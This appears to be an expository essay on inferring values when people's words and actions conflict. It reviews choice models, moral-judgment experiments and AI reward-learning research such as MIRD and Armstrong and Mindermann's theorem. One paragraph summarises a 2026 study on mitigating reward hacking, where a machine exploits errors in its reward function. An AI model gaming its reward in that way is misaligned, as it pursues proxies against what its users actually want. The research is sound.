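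Participants faced the choice twice, and about a third of them switched. The main reason people gave was fairness. They had watched someone receive a shock and wanted to spread the pain more evenly, so they were responding to a difference between the two occasions. If the description of the options left out who had already suffered, the switches would look like noise, and an analyst using the choice formula might attribute them to a low β.

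*Do as I say, don't do as I do* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2015) provides the most direct comparison, with both moral judgments and real decisions about the Ugandan meals. In one version, participants could click a switch to redirect the loss from five children to one, and in the other, they had to drag a photograph of the single child into the path of the loss. Significantly more people judged the intervention permissible in the switch version. The rates at which people intervened did not differ significantly between the versions, though Gold and colleagues warn that this is not evidence that the rates were equal. Across the experiment, people's actions differed significantly from judgments of what was permissible but were related to their judgments of what was right.

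A person acts against her moral verdict only if she does something she judged impermissible or fails to do something she judged required. Someone who thinks it permissible to click the switch, and then doesn't, has done nothing she disapproves of. An analyst who treats "permissible" as "better" will mistake her choice for a conflict.

Moral verdicts can depend on whether a case is real. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (2014), the same researchers used a small game show in which someone could press a button that cost another person their winnings. They asked whether the person with the button should press it. When the show was real, more people said yes if a player had the button than if an audience member did. Among people who only imagined the show, the difference was reversed. Mira's verdict on a collection she has only read about may therefore differ from the one she would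 give standing in front of the box.

### Noise and directional bias

Noise scatters a person's choices, while bias shifts them in one direction. Averaging many readings corrects for kitchen scales that wobble, but not for scales that read 50 grams heavy. The coefficient β describes only noise, and even when β is zero, a person is as likely to choose the better of two options as the worse.

In the shock experiment, someone who picked amounts at random would keep £10 on average. If spending more was always better by the participants' own values, noise could explain why they kept as much as £10, but they kept £12.52, with a margin of error of about £2 for 20 people. If keeping more was always better, noise could bring the imagined figure down to £10, but not to £1.53. In either case, one of the two groups was off in a particular direction. The only alternatives are that people's values favour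 some amount in between, or that the two groups were not judging the same situation.

An analyst can add a directional bias to the formula. Suppose that whenever Mira has real money in her hand, temptation adds t units to the value of keeping it, whatever her values are. Under H1, giving is then better by 1 − t at the moment of choice, and under H2, keeping is better by 1 + t. A negative t describes a pull towards giving, perhaps because the collector is watching. The table shows which hypothesis her three gifts and seven refusals favour when β is 1.

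| Pull on Mira's acts | What her ten acts favour |
|---|---|
| None | Keeping, by 55 to 1 |
| 1 unit towards keeping | Giving, by 1.4 to 1 |
| 1.85 units towards keeping | Giving, by 20 to 1 |
| 1 unit towards giving | Keeping, by about 4,200 to 1 |

The reversal occurs because Mira would rarely give if she preferred to keep her money and was also strongly tempted to keep it. With a pull of 1.85 units, she would give about 5 per cent of the time, so three gifts in ten suggest that she values giving. Lowering β could not produce the reversal, because it only weakens the evidence that she prefers keeping.

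Inferences from her verdicts are just as sensitive to assumptions. If a wish to sound respectable adds 3.2 units to the answer "giving", then choosing that answer nine times out of ten implies that she actually favours keeping by 3 to 1.

The experiments above do not give a single size for the pull that an analyst could apply to everyone. People kept more money than others imagined keeping, and bought fewer daffodils than they had predicted, which could suggest that people behave worse than they say. But correcting for this on the arithmetic test would raise the predicted 4.82 instances of cheating, when the true figure was 0.96. The trolley experiments do not give a consistent correction either. Students redirected the shock to the single mouse 18 percentage points more often than others said they would, but adding 18 points to the British answers about meals would predict that 109 per cent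 of people click the switch.

The correction could instead vary with the situation, with one value for when money is tempting and another for the fear of cheating. That is more plausible, but these experiments differ in too many ways to show which feature determines the correction's direction. The mice and meals experiments, for example, had different victims, harms, distances and participants. Most of the gaps are also between what one group said and what another did, so they give an average shift, not the shift for any one person.

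Calling a gap a bias also requires a view about which side is wrong, and nobody in these experiments observed the participants' true values. FeldmanHall and colleagues suggest that people who read a bare description can't picture the situation and fall back on the duty not to hurt anyone. That may well explain why the two groups differed, but it doesn't settle whether money corrupted the people who had it or the readers had flattering ideas about themselves. The questionnaire after the real version asked whether participants felt watched, how responsible they felt and whether they believed in the shocks. Also asking whether they had done the right thing would have allowed a comparison of verdict and act in the same person, though a participant who left with £12 might have said yes to justify keeping it.

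## Detecting disagreement and keeping the uncertainty

If H1 is true, Mira should give on at least half of her occasions in the long run, because noise can at worst reduce her choices to coin tosses. She gave on three of ten. A fair coin comes up heads three times or fewer in ten tosses 17 per cent of the time, so her record is compatible with valuing giving and acting very unreliably. The longer record, with 30 gifts on a hundred occasions, is not, because a fair coin comes up heads 30 times or fewer in a hundred tosses only about 0.004 per cent of the time.

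The same check applies to her verdicts under H2. If she values keeping, she should say "giving" no more than half the time, and a fair coin would produce nine or more such answers in ten only 1.1 per cent of the time. So with the longer record, unbiased noise explains neither her acts under H1 nor her verdicts under H2. An analyst who skipped the check and fitted β under each hypothesis would still find that the record favours keeping by about 94 to 1.

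Even if the result is too low to be due to chance, the gap has several other possible explanations. Mira may be tempted to keep her money, she may have had none on many of the hundred occasions, or her acts and her answers may express different values. The 0.004 per cent figure also holds only if she chose independently each time. If her refusals are as strongly correlated as in the earlier example, a hundred of them provide about as much evidence as two independent refusals, which is too little to rule out chance.

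### Conflicts that noise can explain

Economists face a version of this problem when they measure someone's attitude to risk. They can offer a choice, such as $14 for certain or a 50% chance of $30, or they can ask what certain sum would be worth as much as the gamble. A person who answers $16 implies that she would turn down the $14. For decades, researchers have found that people pick the safe option more often than their valuations imply. Some concluded that people have no stable preferences, and others that one of the methods is biased.

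*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two percentages can differ even when preferences are stable. Noise pulls both towards 50, and it pulls the percentage from the noisier method further. If one person's preferences are stable and their errors are symmetric, both percentages fall on the same side of 50, but Mira's 30 and 90 per cent fall on opposite sides.

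Requiring errors to be symmetric is stronger than requiring them to average zero. Suppose Mira values giving one unit more than keeping. On 70 per cent of occasions something pulls her 1.5 units towards keeping, and on the other 30 per cent something pulls her 3.5 units towards giving. The pulls average zero, yet she keeps her money 70 per cent of the time. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that any pair of percentages is possible if errors need only average zero.

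Groups are harder to interpret than individuals. In a hypothetical town, 60 per cent of residents value giving, always say so, and give half the time. The other 40 per cent value keeping, say so, and never give. The town as a whole gives on 30 per cent of occasions and endorses giving 60 per cent of the time, although no resident's acts and words fall on opposite sides of 50 per cent. With symmetric errors alone, a mixture of people can produce any gap between acts and words of up to 50 percentage points. The mouse experiment's 84 and 66 per cent are well within that limit and both above 50 per cent.

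O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these limits to 323 earlier experiments and to 424 more in which the same people had made choices and stated valuations. The usual test, which expects equal percentages, rejected stable preferences in 67 per cent of the earlier experiments and 55 per cent of the others. A test that expects only the same side of 50 rejected them in 20 and 12 per cent. (For a group, this test also requires preferences to be spread symmetrically and to be unrelated to noise.)

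But when they linked each person's choices to that person's valuations, and assumed that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, they rejected stable average preferences in about 80 per cent of 84 sets of experiments. The deviations had no consistent direction. Choices looked more cautious than valuations when the gamble had two outcomes and the alternative was a certain sum, and less cautious when the gamble had three outcomes. A rejection may also mean that an assumption is wrong, and the valuations were in fact skewed. Even so, the linked data revealed differences that the group percentages did not show, which is a good reason to collect acts and verdicts from the same people.

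### Comparing trade-offs

A person's conduct and verdicts can favour the same things and still reflect different values. Suppose a researcher varies the sum requested from Mira and the number of people it would help. Her acts might imply that helping one more person is worth £5 to her, while her verdicts imply £20. Noise cannot explain this difference, because it cancels out of these pounds-per-person ratios.

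Swait and Louviere published the standard test for such cases in 1993. The analyst first fits a separate model to each source. He then fits a shared model, in which both sources have the same values and differ only by the scale parameter μ. The separate models always fit at least as well, since they have more freedom. The question is whether they fit better by more than chance would produce, and the measure is

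LR = −2 × (log-likelihood of the shared model − total log-likelihood of the separate models)

If each source has five coefficients, the separate models use ten parameters and the shared model uses six. The analyst compares LR with the chi-squared distribution for four degrees of freedom, which shows how much improvement to expect from four unnecessary parameters. If LR is too large, he rejects shared values and stops, because without common values he can't tell how much of a difference is noise. Otherwise, he can test whether the noise levels are also equal.

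Health researchers use the test routinely. Saloniki, Malley and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing internet and face-to-face surveys as methods for eliciting preferences*, asked 500 people in person and 1,001 online which aspects of quality of life matter most to someone who needs care. The test showed that they could pool the two sets of answers if the model allowed for a difference in noise. *Incorporating end-users’ voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* used the test and found that preferences differed between South Africa and Zimbabwe (χ² = 44.47, p < 0.01), so the researchers analysed the countries separately. The test can also compare one source with itself over time. *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* uses it to check whether people's preferences stay the same through a long series of questions.

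Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest (2000), in *Combining and Comparing Consumers’ Stated Preference Ratings and Choice Responses*, review earlier studies that compared sets of choices, including real with hypothetical ones. After correcting for noise, most of these studies did not reject the hypothesis that preferences were the same across sets. In the paper's own study of Dutch yoghurt buyers, however, the same people's ratings and choices implied significantly different preferences, although the two were strongly correlated.

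Passing the test is weak evidence of shared values when there is little data, and the test cannot detect a bias that affects both sources equally. Mira might give in front of the collector and praise giving to the interviewer because she wants to be liked. Her actual record has only one coefficient, so for her the test only checks whether the two sources point in opposite directions.

### Two confident models

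Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, ask what a machine should do after it finds such a conflict. In their example, Alice says she wants the healthy avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A program that learns from language becomes confident that she prefers toast, and one that learns from behaviour becomes confident that she prefers cake, so at least one of them is wrong. Alice may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to cake in weak moments.

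The product rule works badly here because every hypothesis makes the data from one of the two sources nearly impossible. Rescaling then inflates the small products that remain. Suppose the two programs assign the following likelihoods, each relative to that program's best hypothesis.

| What Alice prefers | Likelihood of her words | Likelihood of her meals | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
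| Toast | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1% |
| Cake | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000001 | 1% |
| Pasta | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 98% |

With equal priors, the calculation gives pasta a probability of 98 per cent, although Alice has neither asked for it nor eaten it. If the two figures for pasta were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, toast and cake would have about 50 per cent each. The result depends on the exact probabilities each model assigns to very unlikely events, which are the probabilities a model of human behaviour is least likely to get right.

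Better models of human bias would help, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues doubt that anyone can make them perfect. They propose using the two inferred reward functions as inputs and considering a broader set of possibilities than those two.

### Alice's flight

The simplest way to combine two reward functions is to add them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe an assistant that has to book Alice a flight from four options. She has said she wants the shortest one, which implies weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past bookings suggest she prefers cheap flights, which implies weights of −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. The table shows the scores.

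| Flight | Stated weights | Observed weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −100 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −70 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −80 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −100 |

Her statement favours the $9 flight and her bookings favour the $1 flight, but the sum favours the five-hour flight for $2, which neither source ranks first. If the assistant had to buy immediately and thought the two sets of weights equally probable, the $2 flight would have the best expected score. But addition produces a single reward function, so the assistant has no remaining uncertainty and no reason to check with Alice. If her statement was accurate, she then spends four extra hours travelling to save $7.

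Alice's bookings imply that she values an hour at about 11 cents, while her statement implies $9. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the assistant to keep all four flights open because each is best for some trade-off between these two sources. The $1 flight is best if an hour is worth less than 25 cents to her, the $2 flight if it is worth between 25 cents and $1.33, the $6 flight between $1.33 and $3, and the $9 flight above $3.

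### Four requirements

Krasheninnikov and colleagues set out four properties, which they call desiderata, for the distribution over reward functions that a machine should end up with.

- **Allowing for separate errors.** Each source may be right about some features and wrong about others. The distribution should therefore include every reward function that takes each weight from one source or the other. For Alice, this adds −1 and −1, and −9 and −9, to the two original pairs.
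- **Intermediate trade-offs.** The distribution should include reward functions for every trade-off between those of the two sources, as with the four flights.
- **Informativeness.** If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the distribution should lead to it too. In the strong version, this holds for each feature separately, so if both sources imply using soap on the dishes, the robot needn't ask about soap.
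- **Balance.** The behaviour that each source recommends should occur about equally often across the distribution.

These requirements conflict. Two sources that agree may both be wrong, and the more a machine relies on their agreement, the less protection it has against a shared mistake.

### MIRD

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), is named after Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' inverse reward design. MIRD mixes the behaviour that the two reward functions produce rather than the functions' weights. It draws each sample from the new distribution as follows.

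1. Pick a random proportion b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of courses of action. Each follows the first reward function with probability b and otherwise follows the second.
3. Treat the whole set as demonstrations by one person, and use inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward function that reproduces its average behaviour.
4. Record that reward function, then start again with a new b.

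For every reward function sampled from MIRD, the average behaviour is a mixture of the behaviours that result from following each source. If the true reward is a weighted sum of features, the true reward from a mixture is the same mixture of the two sources' true rewards. Acting on any reward function from MIRD therefore does no worse than following the worse source. For example, if following Alice's words would earn 10 by her real values and following her habits would earn 4, acting on a sampled reward function earns between 4 and 10. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this worst-case guarantee the best possible bound of its kind, but it gives no protection when both sources are bad.

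A variant called MIRD-IF, for "independent features", also simulates behaviour under reward functions that take some weights from one source and some from the other. The table compares both methods with two simpler ones. The Gaussian method centres a bell curve on the midpoint of the two sets of weights.

| Method | Informative | Allows separate errors | Intermediate trade-offs | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
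| Adding | Medium version | No | No | No |
| Gaussian | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| MIRD | Strong version | No | No | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Weak version | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The guarantee also applies only to the setting in which MIRD simulated the behaviour. In the flight example, a set of purchases split evenly between the $9 and $1 flights averages $5 and five hours. An assistant that dislikes both cost and delay would never reproduce that average, because it would buy one of the middle flights. Only positive weights, as if Alice enjoyed paying more and travelling longer, rank both extremes equally and above both middle flights. An assistant with those weights satisfies the guarantee on these four flights, but it would also book a new flight that cost $20 and took 20 hours.

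Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that a machine moving to a new setting needs a distribution that contains the true reward function, not just one that produces the right behaviour in the old setting. They recommend MIRD-IF when including the true reward function matters more.

### The kitchen experiments

They tested seven methods in a small simulated kitchen. The robot can turn flour into dough and dough into either cake or avocado toast, or it can turn flour directly into pasta. None of these steps is reversible. A separate planner chose the robot's actions by subtracting a penalty for lost options:

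score of an action = expected reward − λ × average loss of future reward

For each reward function in the distribution, the planner calculates the loss as how much less reward the robot could still earn after the action than after doing nothing. Gains don't offset losses, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The robot can therefore begin a plan that will eventually close off options, and pause just before the step that does so.

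In one test, one source strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both mildly favoured pasta. Using MIRD, the robot made dough, which kept cake and toast possible but used up the flour needed for pasta. Using MIRD-IF, it left the flour alone, because both sources might have overrated their favourite dish. When the rewards were added together, it went directly for cake or toast. Krasheninnikov and colleagues count MIRD's dough as a failure if the goal is to allow for separate errors and as a success if the goal is to be informative. The experiment can't show which is better, since that depends on how far the sources can be trusted.

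In another test, a written objective and an inference from a cake already in the room both favoured cake. Every method led the machine to make cake except the Gaussian one, whose bell curve left about a 22 per cent chance that cake was bad. Too much caution can thus stop a machine from doing something that all its evidence supports.

The researchers also set one source to give toast a reward of 1 and the other to give cake a smaller reward, from 0.01 to 0.7. They wanted the robot to make dough and then stop. Adding the two rewards always led the robot to make toast, because toast had the larger reward. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the best at preventing this, although the robot sometimes did nothing because the inferred reward functions penalised dough.

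These results come from a toy kitchen, with five runs for each setting and reward functions mostly written by hand. The experiments test real conflict between sources, unlike MAVRL's corruption tests, which had one true reward throughout. But no people took part, and the robot never asked questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues left learning through questions to future work.

### Later work on several sources

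*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a mathematical case for combining sources. Even unlimited data from one source may fit several reward functions equally well. The paper proves that combining two sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than either has alone, provided neither source's ambiguity contains the other's. It adds that most sources seem to share similar ambiguities within one setting, so evidence from several settings may help more. The result assumes the sources are incomplete but correct. If one is wrong, combining them can rule out the true reward function.

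*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which a machine exploits errors in its reward function. The method trains several networks to estimate the value of each action and measures how much human ratings of the action vary. The machine lowers its confidence in an action when the networks or the raters disagree. This assumes that errors in the reward are limited wherever disagreement is low. That assumption might not hold in Alice's case, because networks trained only on her meals could agree about cake and all be wrong about what she wants.

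### Whether equal treatment is neutral

Krasheninnikov and colleagues want to defer the question of which source is right, but MIRD still weights the sources equally by giving each the same chance of guiding a simulated action. Its inputs are two finished reward functions, so one inferred from a hundred meals counts no more than one inferred from a single remark at lunch. An analyst who wants the longer record to count for more can change the distribution of b, but must then judge how reliable each source is.

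Equal treatment also depends on what is counted. If the assistant separated what Alice tells her friends from what she tells her doctor, and gave those two sources and her meals a third of the weight each, speech would have twice the weight of conduct. In the kitchen, MIRD-IF started from four combinations of weights for cake and toast. One led to cake, two led to toast and one led to neither, so an even spread over reward functions made the behaviour favour toast. With addition, the units matter too. Doubling both of Alice's stated weights does not change her stated preference, but the sum then selects the $6 flight instead of the $2 one.

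If H1 and H2 are equally probable, giving and keeping have the same expected value for Mira. An assistant managing her £20 would have no reason to prefer either, and the slightest change in the probabilities would determine its choice. It can delay the choice without harm by setting the money aside while the collection is open, but once the collection closes, Mira has kept her £20, which is what her conduct favoured.

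The assistant could ask her before then. But asking whether giving is better would only add an eleventh verdict, and acting on her answer would mean trusting what she says over what she does. It would learn more by asking about why her verdicts and conduct differ, such as whether she had £20 with her on the days she refused, or whether she noticed the collection. Those answers could also be wrong, but the assistant could check some of them against her bank balance.

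## Why the data alone cannot say which source is right

Even if the assistant knew exactly what Mira would do and say in every possible situation, it could not work out from that alone whether she values giving or keeping. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this claim in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

### Planners and reward functions

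They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function and a "planner". The planner is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including skill, bias, forgetfulness and weakness of will. The choice formula with a particular β is one example of a planner. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together, and many different pairs produce the same behaviour.

Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits Mira's behaviour, because it can be combined with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs whatever she does. This pair predicts her behaviour perfectly, whether the reward function favours giving, keeping or a collection box of a particular colour.

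The commuter on the coast road was an easier case, because the council could remove the traffic lights and see which road she took. Experiments can't help here, because the observer already knows how every one would turn out. The possible harm is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a machine does without knowing which reward function is right, its loss under some reward function that fits the evidence is at least half the worst possible loss.

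### Why simplicity does not help

A planner that ignores rewards looks like a cheat, and scientists usually deal with such theories by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this fails too. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any pair that predicts Mira's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, which sets a minimum length. Three absurd pairs come close to the minimum:

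- Mira values nothing, and behaves as she does regardless.
- Mira values doing exactly what she does at each moment, and always succeeds.
- Mira hates everything she does, and always picks the worst option.

Reversing both halves of the correct pair also produces a pair that fits the same conduct. If Mira values giving and mostly pursues what she values, the reversed Mira values keeping and mostly pursues the opposite of what she values. The program for the reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer one pair to the other.

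The correct pair probably has a longer description than the three absurd ones, because it has to specify which of Mira's acts are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would have to include details like these. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this part informally and present it as a conjecture. The result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the correct pair had the shortest description.

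### Mira with a negative β

The earlier fits to Mira's record kept β at zero or above. If the analyst also allows negative values, meaning choices worse than chance, H1 fits best with a β of −0.85 for her acts and 2.2 for her verdicts, so she reports her values accurately but tends to act against them. H2 fits best with both signs reversed. The two hypotheses then have the same log-likelihood of −9.36, and more data of the same kind could never distinguish them, because the choice formula depends only on β multiplied by the difference in reward.

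The next table shows how the result changes with the analyst's rule about negative values.

| Where β may be negative | Best log-likelihood, H1 | Best log-likelihood, H2 | What the record favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | −10.18 | −13.04 | Giving, by 17 to 1 |
| Acts only | −9.36 | −13.04 | Giving, by 40 to 1 |
| Verdicts only | −10.18 | −9.36 | Keeping, by 2.3 to 1 |
| Both | −9.36 | −9.36 | Neither |

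Allowing a negative β only for acts means assuming that people may systematically act against their values but don't systematically misreport them, while allowing it only for verdicts means assuming the opposite. When the record contains only one kind of choice, a negative β has the same effect as a bias in one direction, such as temptation or the wish to seem respectable.

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind "normative". A normative assumption favours one pair over another even though both predict the same behaviour, so no observation of behaviour can confirm it. It partly defines what the analyst means by Mira's values. Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of David Hume's point that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is" without extra premises. They also point out that people constantly judge each other's motives and mistakes, and often agree. The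 theorem also applies to people, so they must share many normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation.

### Looking at how a person decides

Two people can behave identically and still reach their decisions in different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand he could beat only with a very unlikely pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and think she probably will, given the cards. Or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him, and think he probably will, given his confidence. Both explanations fit the call, even though their reward functions are exact opposites.

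If someone could inspect the procedure in Alice's head, they could tell whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose. But they would need to know which part of the procedure stands for "the chance that I win". A brain has no labels to suggest which part that is, as variable names do in a computer program.

### Whether verdicts escape the result

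The theorem also covers what Mira tells the analyst about her values, because speaking is behaviour and a complete description of what she does includes everything she says. Her verdicts become evidence of her values only if the analyst assumes that she is using them to report those values.

Stuart Armstrong has worked through a small example. Someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or a phone, and then says either that she is happy with the gift or that she is unhappy. She says she is happy whenever she gets the sword and unhappy whenever she gets the phone. Her reward function has four parts:

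- a, the extra value to her of having the sword rather than the phone;
- b, the value of saying "happy" rather than "unhappy", whatever the gift;
- c, a further value of saying "happy" after getting the sword;
- d, a further value of saying "happy" after getting the phone.

If she is perfectly rational, her words imply that b + c is at least zero and b + d is at most zero. If she is perfectly anti-rational, meaning she always does what is worst by her own values, both inequalities are reversed. Her words don't constrain a in either case, because she did not choose the gift. For example, she may love phones and enjoy complaining about them.

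If we add the normative assumption that expressed regret is accurate, then a is not negative, so she does not prefer the phone. She could still be anti-rational, in which case she likes the sword, wants to lie about liking it, and fails every time.

To rule this out, Armstrong lets her influence which gift she gets. If she tries to get the sword and then says she is pleased with it, a single rational planner explains both. If she tries to avoid it and then says she wanted it, a single anti-rational planner explains both. Someone might also be rational about gifts and anti-rational about speech, or the reverse, but such planners are more complicated, so a preference for simplicity counts against them, especially if she does the same thing many times. That preference could not identify her values on its own, but once the assumption about regret has fixed them, it can help identify her planner.

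Mira is like the person who avoids the sword and says she wanted it. If her verdicts are accurate, she values giving but usually acts against her values.

#### When regret is believable

The assumption is plausible when someone grumbles to a close friend about a present. It is much less plausible when she is thanking a beloved but formal relative for it, and it doesn't apply at all if she is talking about something else. A sensible version would therefore need a long list of the contexts in which regret counts. This weakens the argument from simplicity, because once the rule for interpreting regret has many exceptions, it is hard to tell a complicated bias from a complicated set of values.

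The assumption also needs other assumptions to balance it, because a machine guided only by expressed regret could do well by making sure people never express any.

### Asking people which statements to trust

Asking people when to believe them does not settle which source is right, because their answers are also statements and could also be wrong. A researcher could ask Mira whether the regret she expressed on Tuesday was genuine, or pay people to label which of a thousand statements are lies. But Armstrong points out that anyone who can mislead us about her values can also mislead us about whether she is telling the truth, and that if other people do the labelling, the researcher is using some people's biases to judge others'.

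People also have preferences about which of their own acts and statements should count, which researchers call meta-preferences. If Mira says, "Go by my answers, not by what I do at the collection", she supports H1. If she says, "Judge me by what I do", she supports H2, and the analyst has to trust this statement while distrusting her earlier ones. This is consistent, since people can be honest about their own habit of exaggerating, but the analyst needs some reason to believe this statement more than the ten she has already made.

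Armstrong later proposed choosing a starting point deliberately. People would first pick out the main emotions, such as shame, joy and doubt, and the stories about themselves that they consider important, and train a machine to recognise these. The machine would then use these categories to interpret what people say about their values and about the reliability of their own statements. Armstrong concedes that the categories are human answers too, and that different people and cultures would resolve the inconsistencies in them very differently. He argues that some human judgments are still a safer foundation than others. This is plausible, but someone would again have to decide which judgments those are.

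### Learning biases from data

Another response is to let a program learn how people err instead of telling it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated people who moved around a grid to reach valuable squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, took long detours to avoid them, or were over- or underconfident about the risk of slipping. Each kind also had a noisy version. A neural network learned how each kind planned, and the researchers used it to infer what the person valued.

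Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues added assumptions from the start. They assumed a person plans the same way in similar tasks. In one version, they also assumed the true rewards were known for most tasks. In another, they assumed people plan nearly perfectly, and trained the network on perfect planners before giving it data from biased ones. The table shows how much of the best possible reward a machine earned by acting on the inferred values, averaged over all kinds of simulated people.

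| How the program interpreted behaviour | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed the choice formula | 79.7% |
| Learned the bias, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned the bias, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learned the bias, with neither assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only with an added assumption about rewards or rationality. The version in the last row made the best predictions after the researchers moved the walls. It predicted 72.4 per cent of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started from perfect planning. Yet it had learned almost nothing about what the behaviour was for, as the theorem leads us to expect.

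Even in the successful versions, using networks reduced the reward. For a perfect planner, the networks led to about 87 per cent of the best possible reward, while an exact calculation led to 98 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that, until the networks improve, this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias.

The version with known rewards cannot be used for Mira, because nobody knows her values in any comparable case. The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is also doubtful. Shah and colleagues themselves say that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

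### Assuming that people are roughly rational

The other successful version relied on a prior belief, which most of us hold, that people are roughly rational. This belief rules out the possibility that Mira hates everything she does. It is less useful for choosing between H1 and H2, because under either hypothesis she did worse than chance in one of the two sources, and the belief does not specify whether to expect that lapse in what she does or in what she says.

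The strength of the prior also matters. An analyst who rules out a negative β gets the 17 to 1 in favour of giving. One who considers a negative β a tenth as plausible as other values gets about 4 to 1 from the best fits, and one who considers it half as plausible gets even odds. Mira's record provides no basis for choosing among these priors.

### Deciding which choices count

Armstrong and Mindermann accept the economists' practice of inferring preferences from choices as an approximation, but object that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal may not have wanted to fail. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, and separately John Beshears and colleagues, have studied which choices economists should count when judging a person's welfare.

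An analyst can easily defend excluding a refusal that Mira "made" by walking past a collection box she hadn't seen. But if the analyst also excludes every refusal she made under temptation, only her gifts may remain, and the analyst will conclude that H1 is right because of the assumption that giving in to temptation does not express her values. Someone who thinks that people say nice things to interviewers could likewise discard her verdicts and reach the opposite conclusion.

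A rule of this kind has to specify which circumstances should make no difference to a choice. Armstrong gives three versions of a sale. In the first, the buyer hears an irrelevant number and offers more if the number is high. In the second, the seller either insults or compliments her, and she offers more after a compliment. The third is the same as the second, except that the exchange is broadcast to the world. Her behaviour has the same form each time, but Armstrong would call it a bias in the first case, something in between in the second, and perfectly rational in the third. Nearly everyone agrees about the irrelevant number, but it is much harder to say whether a collector's hopeful look should make a difference to Mira.

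### When the model is nearly right

Suppose the analyst's model of how people turn values into behaviour is close to the truth. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no realistic model will be free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. It therefore matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred values.

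In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove a discouraging result for tasks in which actions vary continuously, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose true reward function is very far from the inferred one. The proof constructs this person by making her behaviour depart from the model's predictions only at the actions the researcher recorded. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

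The encouraging result is an upper limit on the average error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model

The error in the model is the divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and the assumed ones, averaged over the situations she meets. The result requires a condition called strong log-concavity, and c measures how strongly it holds. Roughly, the condition means that raising the reward for an option never makes a person less inclined to choose it. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should not make her more likely to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates the condition.

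Their experiments agreed with the encouraging result. In one, ten people tried to land a simulated spacecraft, and many crashed because they misjudged gravity. The program had to infer where they were trying to land. Its error fell as the researchers moved the assumed model of the pilot from near-perfect towards one that matched these people. This is good evidence, but for a task with only one unknown number. The analysis also assumes that exactly one reward function fits the data best, so it does not address the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

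#### Guarantees for every reward function

Theorems that cover all reward functions are much less encouraging. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors the choice formula tolerates when a program has unlimited data. If the inferred reward function must rank all behaviour correctly, the formula tolerates only a wrong β, as long as it is positive. If the reward function only has to identify the best behaviour, the formula works for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other.

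Under either hypothesis, Mira fails even the weaker condition in one of the two sources. Her most common act is the worse one if H1 is true, and her most common answer is the worse one if H2 is true. The tolerance for a wrong β also applies to one source at a time, not to the ratio of β values between two conflicting sources.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the errors on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all behaviour the same way. They found that if a program is even slightly wrong about how steeply a person discounts future rewards, or about the effects of actions, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, which they describe as very large.

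Small errors in the observed behaviour can be even worse, because for a wide class of models they make it impossible to guarantee any error below 1. This could happen with people who hardly care which option they choose. If β is 1, someone who values giving a hundredth of a unit more than keeping gives 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference of the same size gives 49.75 per cent of the time. They behave almost identically but rank the two options in opposite orders.

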